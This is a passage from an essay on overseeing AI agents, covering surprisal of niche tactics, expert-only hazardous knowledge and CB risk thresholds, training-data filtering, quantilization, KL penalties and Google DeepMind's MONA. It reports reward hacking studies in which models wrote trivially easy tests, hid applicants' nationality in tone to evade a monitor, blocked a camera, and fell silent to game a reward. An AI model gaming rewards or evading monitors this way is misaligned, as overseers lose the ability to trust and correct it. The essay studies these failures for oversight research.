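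If these rules applied to the cases above, the forgotten Erdős papers would rule out any claim to novelty, however much they surprised Bloom. The letter about the wardrobe would count as new but obvious, Move 37 as both new and non-obvious, and the demurrage clause as neither.

Unlike the skilled person, a real overseer knows only a fraction of the record, and nobody chose her to match the field. An examiner can work out the field after reading the invention, but a firm has to appoint an overseer before anyone knows which specialties the agent will draw on. The office manager thought she was supervising a price negotiation and had no reason to expect she would need to know how people charter ships.

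### Fifty forecasts and one charterer

Suppose the manufacturer tries to solve this by asking 50 employees what the freight agent might offer. One of them used to charter ships and gives the clause a probability of 0.4. The other 49 know no more than the manager and give it 0.001. The firm takes the average:

average forecast = (0.4 + 49 × 0.001) / 50 = 0.00898

surprisal = −log₂ 0.00898 = 6.8 bits

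This improves on the manager's 10.0 bits, but asking the charterer alone would have left only 1.3. If the firm prepares for anything with at least a 5% chance, it would prepare for the clause based on the charterer's forecast, but not based on the group's forecast of 0.9%. Using the median would be worse, because it is only 0.1% and the charterer's opinion has no effect on it.

Asking more people who don't know the trade makes the average less useful. The surprisal is 3.6 bits with five people, one of them the charterer, and 9.1 bits with 500. Averaging works well when people make different mistakes that partly cancel out, but here 49 people have the same gap in their knowledge.

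Averaging does offer some protection, because a simple average of 50 forecasts can never be more than log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, worse than the best of them, whoever made it. If the firm had asked only one employee and chosen badly, it would have been left with 10.0 bits. Asking the charterer is better only if the firm already knows that chartering is the relevant specialty.

The firm could make better use of the group by having everyone list the actions they consider at least 5% likely and keeping every entry. The clause would then stay on the list even though only one person named it. But 50 people with six entries each could produce a list of up to 300, far too many for the manager to prepare for. Alternatively, the employees could talk before giving their forecasts. If the charterer's explanation led the others to raise their forecasts to 0.2, the average would leave 2.3 bits of surprise.

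### Getting knowledge to the decision

Knowledge inside an organisation helps only if the people making the decision have it. AISI's staff specialise in security and surely knew about social engineering before the test, but AISI still left internet access open based on a judgment about weaker models. It now requires its evaluators to justify internet access each time, and it is introducing monitoring that can block actions as they happen. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the failure common to several recent incidents. Monitoring gives somebody a chance to recognise an action that nobody foresaw, but an alert does little good if the person who receives it doesn't know the specialty.

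Oversight is hardest when the overseer doesn't realise that she needs help. The manager may read the demurrage clause as an ordinary sentence about delays, and the furniture shop's manager may read "without prejudice" as politeness, so neither would think of calling a specialist.

Overseers can get help with a niche tactic because some people already know it well. The agent, or a second model that reads its drafts, could attach a note that the sentence is a standard term in ship chartering and commits the firm to a daily charge. The manager would then know whom to ask. Such a note would have been less useful for move 37, because no group of people played such moves. The note also has to be accurate, and most of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed doubted whether agents were taking the actions they reported. A second model could catch some of the first one's errors, but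 it could also miss the same things.

Many firms will have no charterer to ask. They could pay a broker for an hour, or forbid the agent to agree to any term that the manager can't explain in her own words. The rule is cheaper, but the firm would lose some good deals, such as the lower rate the agent sought by offering the clause.

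## When ordinary expert knowledge is dangerous

An overseer can miss a niche tactic such as the demurrage clause because she doesn't know the method. Other outputs are dangerous because of the knowledge they contain, even if she expected them. Expert-only knowledge has been written down, but normally only trained specialists can find, understand or apply it. A web-scale corpus contains a lot of it, in textbooks, journals and professional forums.

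A model could give knowledge that only experts have to someone who wants to do harm. It could also produce something that looks routine to its overseer but that an expert would immediately recognize as harmful.

### Two common drugs

Suppose a care home has an agent draw up its residents' medication charts. One resident takes simvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, and a doctor has just prescribed clarithromycin, an antibiotic, for her chest infection. The agent puts both drugs on her chart for the week. The manager checks the names and doses against the prescriptions, finds no mistakes and approves the chart.

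A pharmacist would have stopped it, because clarithromycin blocks an enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, which then builds up in the blood and can cause serious muscle damage. Patients normally pause simvastatin until they finish the antibiotic. The manager could have predicted every line of the chart, but she couldn't recognise what was wrong with it. Like the demurrage clause, the chart wouldn't have stood out in a search for unusual text.

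Sharing knowledge that usually only experts have can also protect people. If the resident's daughter asks a chatbot about the two drugs and it tells her to ring the pharmacist before the next dose, she learns something few people outside medicine know, and this makes her mother safer.

Two rough formulas show what each risk depends on:

risk from passing on knowledge = P(recipient attempts harm) × [P(success with the output) − P(success without it)] × size of the harm

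risk from overlooked harm = P(output is harmful) × P(reviewer misses it) × size of the harm

The size of the harm depends on the hazard, but the other terms depend mostly on who receives the output, who reviews it and how often the model makes a dangerous mistake. Suppose the agent puts a dangerous pair of drugs on 20 of every 10,000 charts. A manager who misses 95% of these pairs will approve 19 of them, while a pharmacist who reviews the same charts and misses 5% will approve one.

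Neither formula includes corpus novelty. It can matter indirectly, because knowledge that is common on the web is often easy to find without a model, which raises the chance of success without the output. But a fact can appear thousands of times in pharmacy texts and still be inaccessible to people who don't read them.

### Known weapons and novel weapons

Anthropic assesses its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons, while CB-2 covers help with novel ones. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* describes CB-2 as the point at which a model would let a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a novel weapon.

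In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, its most capable general release at the time. Anthropic (2026) treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities and concludes that it doesn't reach CB-2. Experts who probed the model for dangerous abilities found that it struggled to generate new ideas and sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on papers' abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area didn't notice.

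The CB-1 finding is a precaution, and nobody has demonstrated that the model can do this. When Anthropic assessed the comparable Mythos 5.1, it said it was hard to be fully confident that any model passes the threshold. Anthropic applies the same precaution to Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026.

At least one major developer treats known content as a risk of its own. Anthropic runs automated filters on Opus 5.5 that try to block requests for help with known weapons, although the model is poor at producing novel ideas in biology and chemistry. Anthropic also restricts some biology research that could be used for good or harm, even though it judges the model to be below CB-2.

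The conclusion about CB-2 is hard for outsiders to check because it comes from experts' conversations with a model, which an outside group can't easily repeat. When MCNAIR reviewed the earlier decision on Mythos 5.1, it raised the decision's dependence on evaluations that take a lot of human work. MCNAIR knew of no automated test for the threshold newer than one from May 2026.

The two thresholds also concern different recipients. Someone with basic training may need help with nearly everything, while a team of specialists may need only the rarest expertise. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's tests and risks, likewise distinguishes people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons from people who already have the expertise. Anthropic judges that the model would give the first group limited help, and is less certain how much it would speed up the second.

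### A test of laboratory know-how

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists the Virology Capabilities Test among the tests Anthropic uses for CB-1. SecureBio, an organisation that evaluates biological risks from AI, introduced it in 2025. The test has 322 questions about practical laboratory work. Many are about why an experiment has gone wrong, and some include images. The test leaves out overtly hazardous material. It tests expert-only knowledge, since working virologists know such things and other people mostly don't.

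Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives experts' score on the text-only virology questions as 21.1%. This low score may be partly due to the multiple-response format, in which people must pick out every correct statement and no others to get any credit. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 75% of the time would get all five right only about 24% of the time. Virology is also a broad field, and a specialist in one group of viruses may never have worked with another.

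In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the full test. It outscored every expert who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June, scored about 54%.

Another SecureBio test, *World-Class Bio*, covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists in the world have. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it, higher than every expert who took the test, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Reflection AI reports that every model it tested beat the expert reference score on a companion test about particular human pathogens.

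These comparisons are rough. The experts' 21.1% covers only text questions, while GPT-5.5's 52.0% also covers questions with images, so the scores don't establish that the model knows two and a half times as much. SecureBio often gives each expert only some of the questions, and a person's score on a few questions is unreliable. Still, the models have clearly learned a great deal of practical virology. The scores don't show whether an untrained person could use that knowledge.

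### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet without AI tools, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off.

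Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the laboratory work of producing a virus, starting with basic skills such as measuring small volumes of liquid. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and they chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

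The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 people without them (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. The models came closest to a clear benefit in growing cells, where 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they actually saw, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the data from all five tasks, which they had not planned to do, and estimated that models make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to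 2.62. The true effect could be slight harm or a substantial benefit, but the analysis gives an 85.5% probability that models help.

Participants with models also got further. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for all but one step, the share of participants who reached it was larger in the group with models. This matters because somebody with more than eight weeks might finish what these participants only started.

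The researchers attribute the gap between test scores and laboratory results to the fact that experts write the questions in tests like SecureBio's. A novice may not know what to ask, and may not recognise a wrong or incomplete answer. In the task that depended most on choosing the right materials, the models frequently recommended the wrong ones. Participants with models made their first requests sooner than those without, but both groups' requests were correct about equally often. In the cell-growing task, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

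So the novices were in much the same position as the care-home manager. Someone who can't tell a good answer from a bad one makes a poor reviewer, but she will also find it hard to misuse what a model tells her. This gives some protection, but less as models become more accurate, because users have fewer mistakes to catch. The trial used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. On the other hand, participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, which a real novice would have to do.

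### The objection that the information is public

One could object that a model adds no risk by repeating expert-only knowledge, since that knowledge is already in writing. In a footnote, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues more narrowly that a model probably gives limited extra help to a person who can connect it to a search tool, because she could use the search tool herself.

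In terms of the first formula, the objection is that the output doesn't change the chance of success. That would be true if access to a text were enough to use it, but a person also has to find the right text, choose between texts that disagree, and work out what to do when the instructions fail.

The drug example shows how people can fail to find public information. The leaflet in a box of simvastatin warns against clarithromycin, so the warning is public and already in the building, but the manager doesn't read it because she has no reason to suspect a problem. Choosing a method is difficult because a search may return a dozen, some outdated and some meant for a different case, and a specialist knows which to ignore. Troubleshooting is harder still, since written instructions describe what should happen and a novice needs to know which step went wrong. A model can answer a question about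 the novice's particular failure, at least if she can describe it.

In the trial, the group without models could use most of the public web for 39 sessions, but 71 of its 76 members did not complete the central tasks. This is good evidence that public information is often not enough for a novice. However, the group with models did no better on the main measure, so the trial doesn't show that the models of 2025 supplied what was missing. The objection is therefore wrong as a general principle, though it may have been close to the truth for those users and models.

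The argument is probably more convincing for recipients who are already experts. A trained virologist can find and judge the literature without help, so a model may mostly save her time. That can matter too, but it is a different kind of help from making an impossible project possible.

### Answers that a reviewer can't check

The best-known measurement of the gap between experts and other capable people comes from GPQA, a test published in 2023. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 448 multiple-choice questions by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. The writers tried to make the questions impossible to answer by searching the web. Experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even though they could use the web freely and spent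 more than half an hour per question on average.

Someone who guesses at random would get 25%. If people either know an answer or guess evenly among the four options, and k is the share of answers they know, then:

score = k + (1 − k) / 4

By this formula, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the outsiders about 12%. The assumption is crude, because people can often rule out one or two options, but the estimate shows how little the outsiders gained from half an hour of searching.

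An overseer only has to check an answer, not come up with one, but checking can also be hard. The outsiders had the correct answer in front of them, as one of the four options, and usually failed to pick it. An overseer is also unlikely to spend half an hour on each output, and nobody tells her which ones are hard. However, most of what an agent produces is much easier to check than GPQA, whose writers chose questions that outsiders would find difficult.

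Models have since overtaken both groups. The best model scored 39% when the test came out, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that leading models passed the experts' range within about a year. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 91.3%. Recent scores are often for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong, so they are hard to compare with the experts' original 65%. That hardly changes the conclusion for reviewers.

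An overseer from outside the field would benefit from relying on such a model, since it would be right far more often than she would. But about nine in 100 of its answers would be wrong, and she would have little chance of telling which. Anthropic's testers found errors of this kind in Opus 5.5's work, which users noticed only if they knew the field.

GPQA measures whether people can spot an incorrect answer, but nothing on the resident's chart was incorrect. The agent had copied both prescriptions accurately, and the harm came from giving the two drugs together. A reviewer who checked each drug's dose separately would have found both normal. So a reviewer may need even more expertise to notice a harm than to notice a factual mistake.

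### Removing knowledge from the training data

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. This is most useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A company can put filters around a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't control what people do with a downloaded copy. Earlier methods trained a finished model not to use the knowledge, but people could undo this with a modest amount of further training.

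O'Brien and colleagues instead removed the knowledge before training. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on subjects related to biological threats, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of these terms. In their strictest version, they removed all such documents, 8.42% of those in the main stage of training. In a more selective version, a small model trained on expert-labelled examples reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train each model.

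O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and asked them questions about threat-related but harmless biology. The original questions measured knowledge poorly, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer without seeing the question. They also ran a version in which the model rated each possible answer separately. On that version, the models trained on filtered data scored about the same as chance, and they showed no noticeable loss of general ability.

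The filtered models also remained resistant to learning the removed material when the researchers trained them further on about 300 million tokens of similar text. This resistance lasted through more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood. Someone determined could train for longer but would need suitable text, and making the original collection of documents and questions cost more than $200,000.

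Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for changing behaviour. In other studies, removing toxic text did not reliably make models harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that knowledge can be filtered more precisely, since a technical fact comes from a few documents, while a model can pick up rudeness almost anywhere. Their own results come from small models and multiple-choice questions, and a larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the remaining data.

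A more serious limit is that a filtered model can still use dangerous knowledge that it reads later. The filtered models did well when the researchers gave them a passage that contained the answer. An agent that can search the web may therefore recover much of what the filter removed. Circuit breaking, another safeguard, disrupts a model's processing of dangerous material, and it made the models worse at using such passages. But none of the models withstood an attack that combined further training with a passage to read.

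O'Brien and colleagues think this weakness could be useful when a company runs the model itself. The company could keep the removed knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only when working for trusted users. A vaccine researcher and an anonymous user would get different answers from the same model, which makes sense if the danger depends on who receives the answer.

Filtering the training data also changes an output's corpus novelty without changing its danger. Suppose a developer removes a hazardous document from the training data, and an agent later finds it on the web and repeats it to a user. The passage is now new relative to the corpus, but the user learns the same thing as if the document had never been removed.

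Removing knowledge can be the wrong remedy for harm that an overseer overlooks. If a developer filtered out texts about dangerous drug interactions, the care home's agent would be less likely to notice that a resident shouldn't take simvastatin and clarithromycin together. The manager needs more of this knowledge when she approves the chart. She could get it from a pharmacist, or from software that checks each new prescription against the drugs a resident already takes.

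## Whether staying close to human data keeps a model foreseeable

Developers limit how far reinforcement learning can move a model from its base model. These limits can keep some harmful actions rare, but they don't account for what an overseer expects. Developers can limit surprise directly by training an agent to take only steps whose value an overseer can see, and firms can do so by giving the overseer better information.

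### Choosing among the better human-like actions

An agent that always picks the highest-scoring action may pick one that scores well only because the score leaves something out. Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the agent pursue the score less hard. The agent starts from a base distribution, such as a model of what people do, and ranks its actions by score. It then picks at random from the best fraction f, weighting each action by its base probability. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests that a human-like base distribution directs the agent towards "safer and more predictable strategies".

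The limit on each action follows from the arithmetic. Discarding everything outside the best fraction leaves a total probability of f, and scaling this back up to 1 multiplies each remaining action's probability by 1/f. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the result as:

P(action under quantilization) ≤ P(action under the base distribution) / f

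With f at 1%, an action that the base model takes one time in a million can become at most 100 times as likely, or one in 10,000. Average harm can also rise by at most a factor of 100, unless the base distribution's harms are offset by large benefits that the score also ignores. In that case, the agent could cause the harms without the benefits.

Carey tested quantilization on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, each with a flawed score. In all three, agents that maximised the score gamed it, and quantilizers outperformed them on the true measure. Quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation in only one task, so they may not always be worth the extra effort.

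The formula protects people from actions that are rare under the base model. It gives the office manager almost no protection from the demurrage clause, because the base model already gives the clause a probability of 0.4 in negotiations about hiring a ship. With f at 1%, the upper bound is 0.4 divided by 0.01, or 40, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Even with f at 40%, the agent would offer the clause every time if offers containing it had the best scores.

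Most of the increase comes from the prompt, before any limit applies. A prompt about hiring a ship already makes the clause 200,000 times as likely as it is across the whole corpus. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) suggests treating a prompted language model as a quantilizer whose f is the chance that a person would write that prompt. For most detailed prompts f is very small, so any guarantee relative to human text as a whole is very weak.

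The limit also weakens when an agent makes several choices in a row. If it quantilizes separately at each of six steps with f at 10%, it can multiply the probability of a whole sequence by up to a million, so a one-in-a-million plan could become certain. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

An agent could instead choose among complete plans. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, describes sampling many plans from a language model and keeping the best as a natural way to do this. Selecting from the top 1% of plans (f = 1%) takes roughly 100 samples, which uses a lot of compute. According to the post, the base distribution may also be untrustworthy, because a prompt that asks for a good person's plan might produce the plan of somebody who only thinks he is good.

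### The KL penalty

Developers of chatbots more often use a KL penalty. During reinforcement learning, the training algorithm tries to maximise:

average reward − λ × KL(trained model‖base model)

The number λ is the penalty for each bit of departure. An agent will make an action more common only if the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

The penalty can favour the less foreseeable of two actions. Suppose the freight agent could get equally good rates by always offering the clause or always asking for a discount. The base model assigns a probability of 0.05 to asking for a discount, because people in the trade rarely do, and the manager assigns it 0.5.

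| | Departure from the base model | Manager's surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent always offers the clause | 1.3 bits | 10.0 bits |
| Agent always asks for a discount | 4.3 bits | 1.0 bit |

The rewards are equal and the clause incurs a smaller penalty, so training would favour the clause. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *MONA* that this "distance" is not directly connected to how dangerous, hard to supervise or surprising a model's behaviour is. They add that the penalty's strength is hard to set when overseers can't detect the behaviour they want to prevent.

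A KL limit can also be much looser on rare actions than quantilization, because it restricts an average. Quantilization with f at 1% never moves a model more than 6.6 bits from its base. Suppose developers instead allow any change of up to 6.6 bits, and the agent spends the whole allowance on a one-in-a-million action. The action's new probability, p, then satisfies:

p × log₂(p / 0.000001) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p) / 0.999999) = 6.6

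The solution is about 0.38, so the agent could take the action 38% of the time, whereas quantilization would limit it to one time in 10,000.

### When the base model only approximates people

A base model imperfectly imitates the people who wrote its corpus, so an agent can stay close to its base model without staying close to those people. Cohen and colleagues show that KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never longer than the distance through a third.

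For example, suppose a base model is trained to imitate engineers who never delete their only backup. Its limited training examples don't rule out deletion, so it gives deletion a probability of one in 1,000. The divergence of the engineers from the base model is only about 0.001 bits. An agent that copies the base model exactly has a divergence of 0 bits from it, but the agent's divergence from the engineers is infinite because it sometimes deletes the only backup, which they never do.

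Cohen and colleagues also prove a theorem about an idealised imitator in situations that have never occurred before. The imitator considers every computer program that could describe the demonstrators. It gives shorter programs more weight at the start, then shifts weight towards those that predict the demonstrators well.

Take any program that fits the data so far, and add an instruction to pursue maximum reward once some event happens. The event might be the first invoice in a new currency. Until then, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of past data can tell them apart. If the extra instruction is 30 bits long, the altered program starts with about a billionth of the original's weight and keeps that share. An agent can therefore switch to pursuing maximum reward at a cost of about 30 bits, however long it carries on afterwards. (The figure of 30 is invented, and a real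 instruction would probably be longer.)

More training data helps little, because simple new events keep happening. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. However, the theorem concerns an idealised imitator that nobody can build, and it shows only that a reward-seeking policy exists within the limit. A given training method may never find that policy.

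### A teacher who says nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open base model, wrote the student's lines. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive another model rated the reply. A fixed budget limited the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation.

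With a budget of 20 nats (about 29 bits), the agents learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Because empty turns are short, the agent could fit in many before the conversation reached its maximum length. With a budget of 10 nats, the agents used nearly all of it to move towards the same silence, with moderate success.

Most of the agents' departure from Mixtral's predictions came in the first few turns. Once a conversation contains several silent turns, Mixtral predicts more of them, so silence becomes typical in that context. In longer conversations with the same limit on total departure, the agents were silent at least as often. Behaviour can therefore change completely even when the average departure per word is low.

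A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a pattern that occurs about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in real conversations behave this way even that often. If they are right, the agent was further from people than from the model that imitated them.

The experiment also separates two meanings of "unpredictable": hard to predict during a conversation and hard to foresee beforehand. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and judged the base model "more complex/unpredictable" than the 20-nat agents in 96% of cases. A silent teacher is extremely easy to predict after a few turns, but few overseers would have foreseen the silence unless they knew that an empty reply earned half the maximum reward. Anyone who read a transcript would have recognised the failure at once.

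The study was small. It had three training runs at the larger budget and four at the smaller, and the researchers discarded one of the four because its agent had not learned to earn much reward.

### Avoiding what a demonstrator might never do

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The second rule also excludes actions when the imitator is unsure whether the demonstrator would take them. A cautious imitator uses the lowest probability that any plausible account of the demonstrator gives for each action. If three accounts give deleting a backup probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and 0, the imitator uses 0.

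The resulting probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the true account is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A KL limit measured from this imitator is then at least as strict as one measured from the demonstrator. The imitator asks for help less often over time, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of it.

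This would make the agent act more like the people it imitates, but the overseer may not be one of them. An agent that imitated charterers would still offer the clause. If the office manager were the only demonstrator, the agent would mostly do things she might do, so she would foresee more of its actions, but it would know no more about shipping than she does.

Any finite limit on KL divergence from the base model rules out actions to which the base model gives zero probability, although language models rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero. Some other measures of distance are worse. Cohen and colleagues show, for example, that with total variation distance, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even when the base model is perfectly trustworthy.

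A limit can also help people recognise harm, as the maintainer did in the British test of July 2026. If an agent mostly keeps to methods people already use, some specialist would understand most of what it does, though its overseer may not.

### Rewarding steps that an overseer understands

Developers can instead build the overseer's judgment into training. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) to do this. MONA addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, but only when the hack needs more than one step.

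Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that follow it:

credit for step 1 = reward 1 + reward 2 + reward 3 + …

A step that sets up a later hack gets credit when the hack pays off, even if the overseer has no idea why the reward was high. MONA uses a different sum:

credit for step 1 = reward 1 + approval 1

Training then works as follows:

1. The agent takes one step, such as writing a set of tests or sending a message.
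2. The overseer scores how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
3. The algorithm adds this score to any immediate reward and adjusts the agent's behaviour for that step alone.
4. The agent takes the next step, and nothing it earns there changes the credit for earlier steps.

Under MONA, the overseer only has to see why a step would help once the agent has proposed it, so she can approve a step she didn't predict. The agent has no reason to learn a plan whose benefit she can't see. MONA therefore limits the agent to steps she can recognise as helpful and results she can foresee.

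### Three tests of MONA

In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests earned reward for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write very easy tests and then poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA received the same feedback. It earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

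The second experiment used artificial loan applications. The model had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, and then accept or reject it based on the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always indicated the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with more doubt, then based its decision on that difference. The monitor detected almost none of this. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without information about nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

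In the third, a simple agent on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected the box falling. Ordinary training led the agent to block the camera with one box so that it could score twice. With MONA, it pushed in a single box as intended.

The approval has to come from a prediction of a step's outcome, rather than from the outcome itself. In a variation on the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of a model finish each task and used the result as the approval score. Because the score now depended on what the agent's step led to, a hidden signal could be rewarded again, and the agent soon learned to signal nationality to the fixed copy.

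### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA can outperform the people it learns from. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval scores accurately measure how well an expert would do after each step, ideal training produces an agent at least as good as the expert. But the overseer's limits keep the agent from learning some good plans as well as bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues think a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way, because people didn't see its value beforehand.

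MONA also doesn't help when a single step can do the harm. In the programming experiment, a model could, in one step, write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Developers can choose shorter steps, but the freight agent needs only one message to offer the demurrage clause, and the manager may approve the clause without understanding it.

The method also removes only an incentive that training would otherwise create. The base model already offers the clause in 40% of such negotiations, and will probably keep doing so unless the manager gives it a lower score. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They gave that advice before the British test, and some developers might now accept a larger loss of performance.

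Better-informed overseers would approve more good plans. Farquhar and colleagues suggest asking a research team or opening a prediction market, in which people bet on the result. But they warn that traders who noticed the nationality hidden in a loan summary might correctly bet on a high reward without mentioning it, and the overseer would then approve the trick.

### Matching specialists to tasks

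A firm often can't tell in advance which specialist should oversee an agent, and if it uses a large panel, the one informed forecast can get lost among the others. The firm could instead choose the specialist after the agent has drafted an action, because the relevant specialty is often clear from the draft.

A second AI model could read each draft, identify its field and send it to somebody who works in that field. This takes time, so it suits reviewing contracts better than overseeing an agent that issues hundreds of commands an hour.

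If no specialist is available, the second model could review the draft, since a model trained on much the same data as the agent should have learned most of the same trades.

The shared corpus also creates a difficulty. The reviewer would find the demurrage clause as ordinary as the agent does. An alarm that went off when the reviewer was surprised would ignore the clause, which has a surprisal of only 1.3 bits. A better alarm would compare the reviewer's expectation with the manager's:

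gap = log₂(reviewer's probability / manager's probability) = log₂(0.4 / 0.001) = 8.6 bits

A large gap means the action is normal in the trade but the manager probably wouldn't expect it. To calculate the gap, the firm has to estimate what she expects. She could write down her forecasts, or another model could estimate them from her background. Škrjanec and Demberg had some success predicting reading times with models matched to readers' backgrounds, but nobody knows whether the method would work for plans.

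### An independent critic

A reviewer can know about a danger and still fail to report it. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this with 64 invented descriptions of medical scans, each including a small growth in the lung and a life-threatening problem, such as air trapped around the lung. Shin asked several models for a detailed work-up of the growth. GPT-4o mentioned the life-threatening problem in 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%. When asked for all significant findings, both mentioned it nearly every time.

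In a further test, GPT-4o-mini wrote 24 reports under the narrow instruction and left out the dangerous finding every time. Shin gave these reports, with the original descriptions, to Sonnet 4.6 and asked it to flag any critical omission. Sonnet 4.6 caught all 24 omissions. On 24 matching descriptions without a dangerous finding, it raised three false alerts, none of which described a nonexistent emergency.

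Sonnet itself left out about half of the dangerous findings when it was given the narrow task. It therefore seems to have succeeded as a critic in large part because it was asked an open question, and perhaps less because it knew more. A model doing a task may be poorly placed to report what lies outside that task, even if it has all the relevant facts.

Some models may need a critic less than others. In 24 cases, Claude Opus 4.8 reported the dangerous finding 96% of the time, even when the instructions explicitly forbade it to mention anything else. In the responses Shin could score, GPT-5 never reported it under the narrow instruction.

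These results come from a single-author preprint, and AI models judged the answers. The task was also easier than much real oversight, because each description stated the dangerous finding outright. On the care home's chart, by contrast, each prescription was harmless alone, so a critic would have to know how the two drugs interact.

False alerts could become a burden. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 reports and leaves out something critical in 100 of them. If the critic catches all 100 but also raises an alert on one in eight of the others, a person will receive about 1,340 alerts, and only about 7% of them will matter. Twenty-four cases are too few to measure the false-alert rate precisely, but even a 2% rate would produce more false alerts than real ones.

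### What people must take on trust

If a reviewer tells the office manager that the clause commits the firm to a daily charge, she can foresee the clause's effect. But she can't easily check the explanation, so she must trust that it is correct and includes everything important, and that the reviewer would have told her about any other problem in the draft.

A model that reviews another model's work may miss errors because both learned the same mistakes from the same web pages. Suppose an agent misdescribes 5% of the contract terms it uses. If the reviewer misses one in ten of these errors, 0.5% of all the descriptions will be wrong and uncaught. If shared mistakes cause it to miss six in ten, that rises to 3%. Using a reviewer from a different developer might help, but both developers probably trained on much of the same web.

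People may also rely too heavily on a reviewer that is usually right. Shin cites an experiment in which doctors who received inaccurate advice about chest X-rays did roughly 40% worse than those who received accurate advice. This happened whether the researchers attributed the advice to an AI or a person. When a reviewer wrongly raises no objection, the manager has even less to question.

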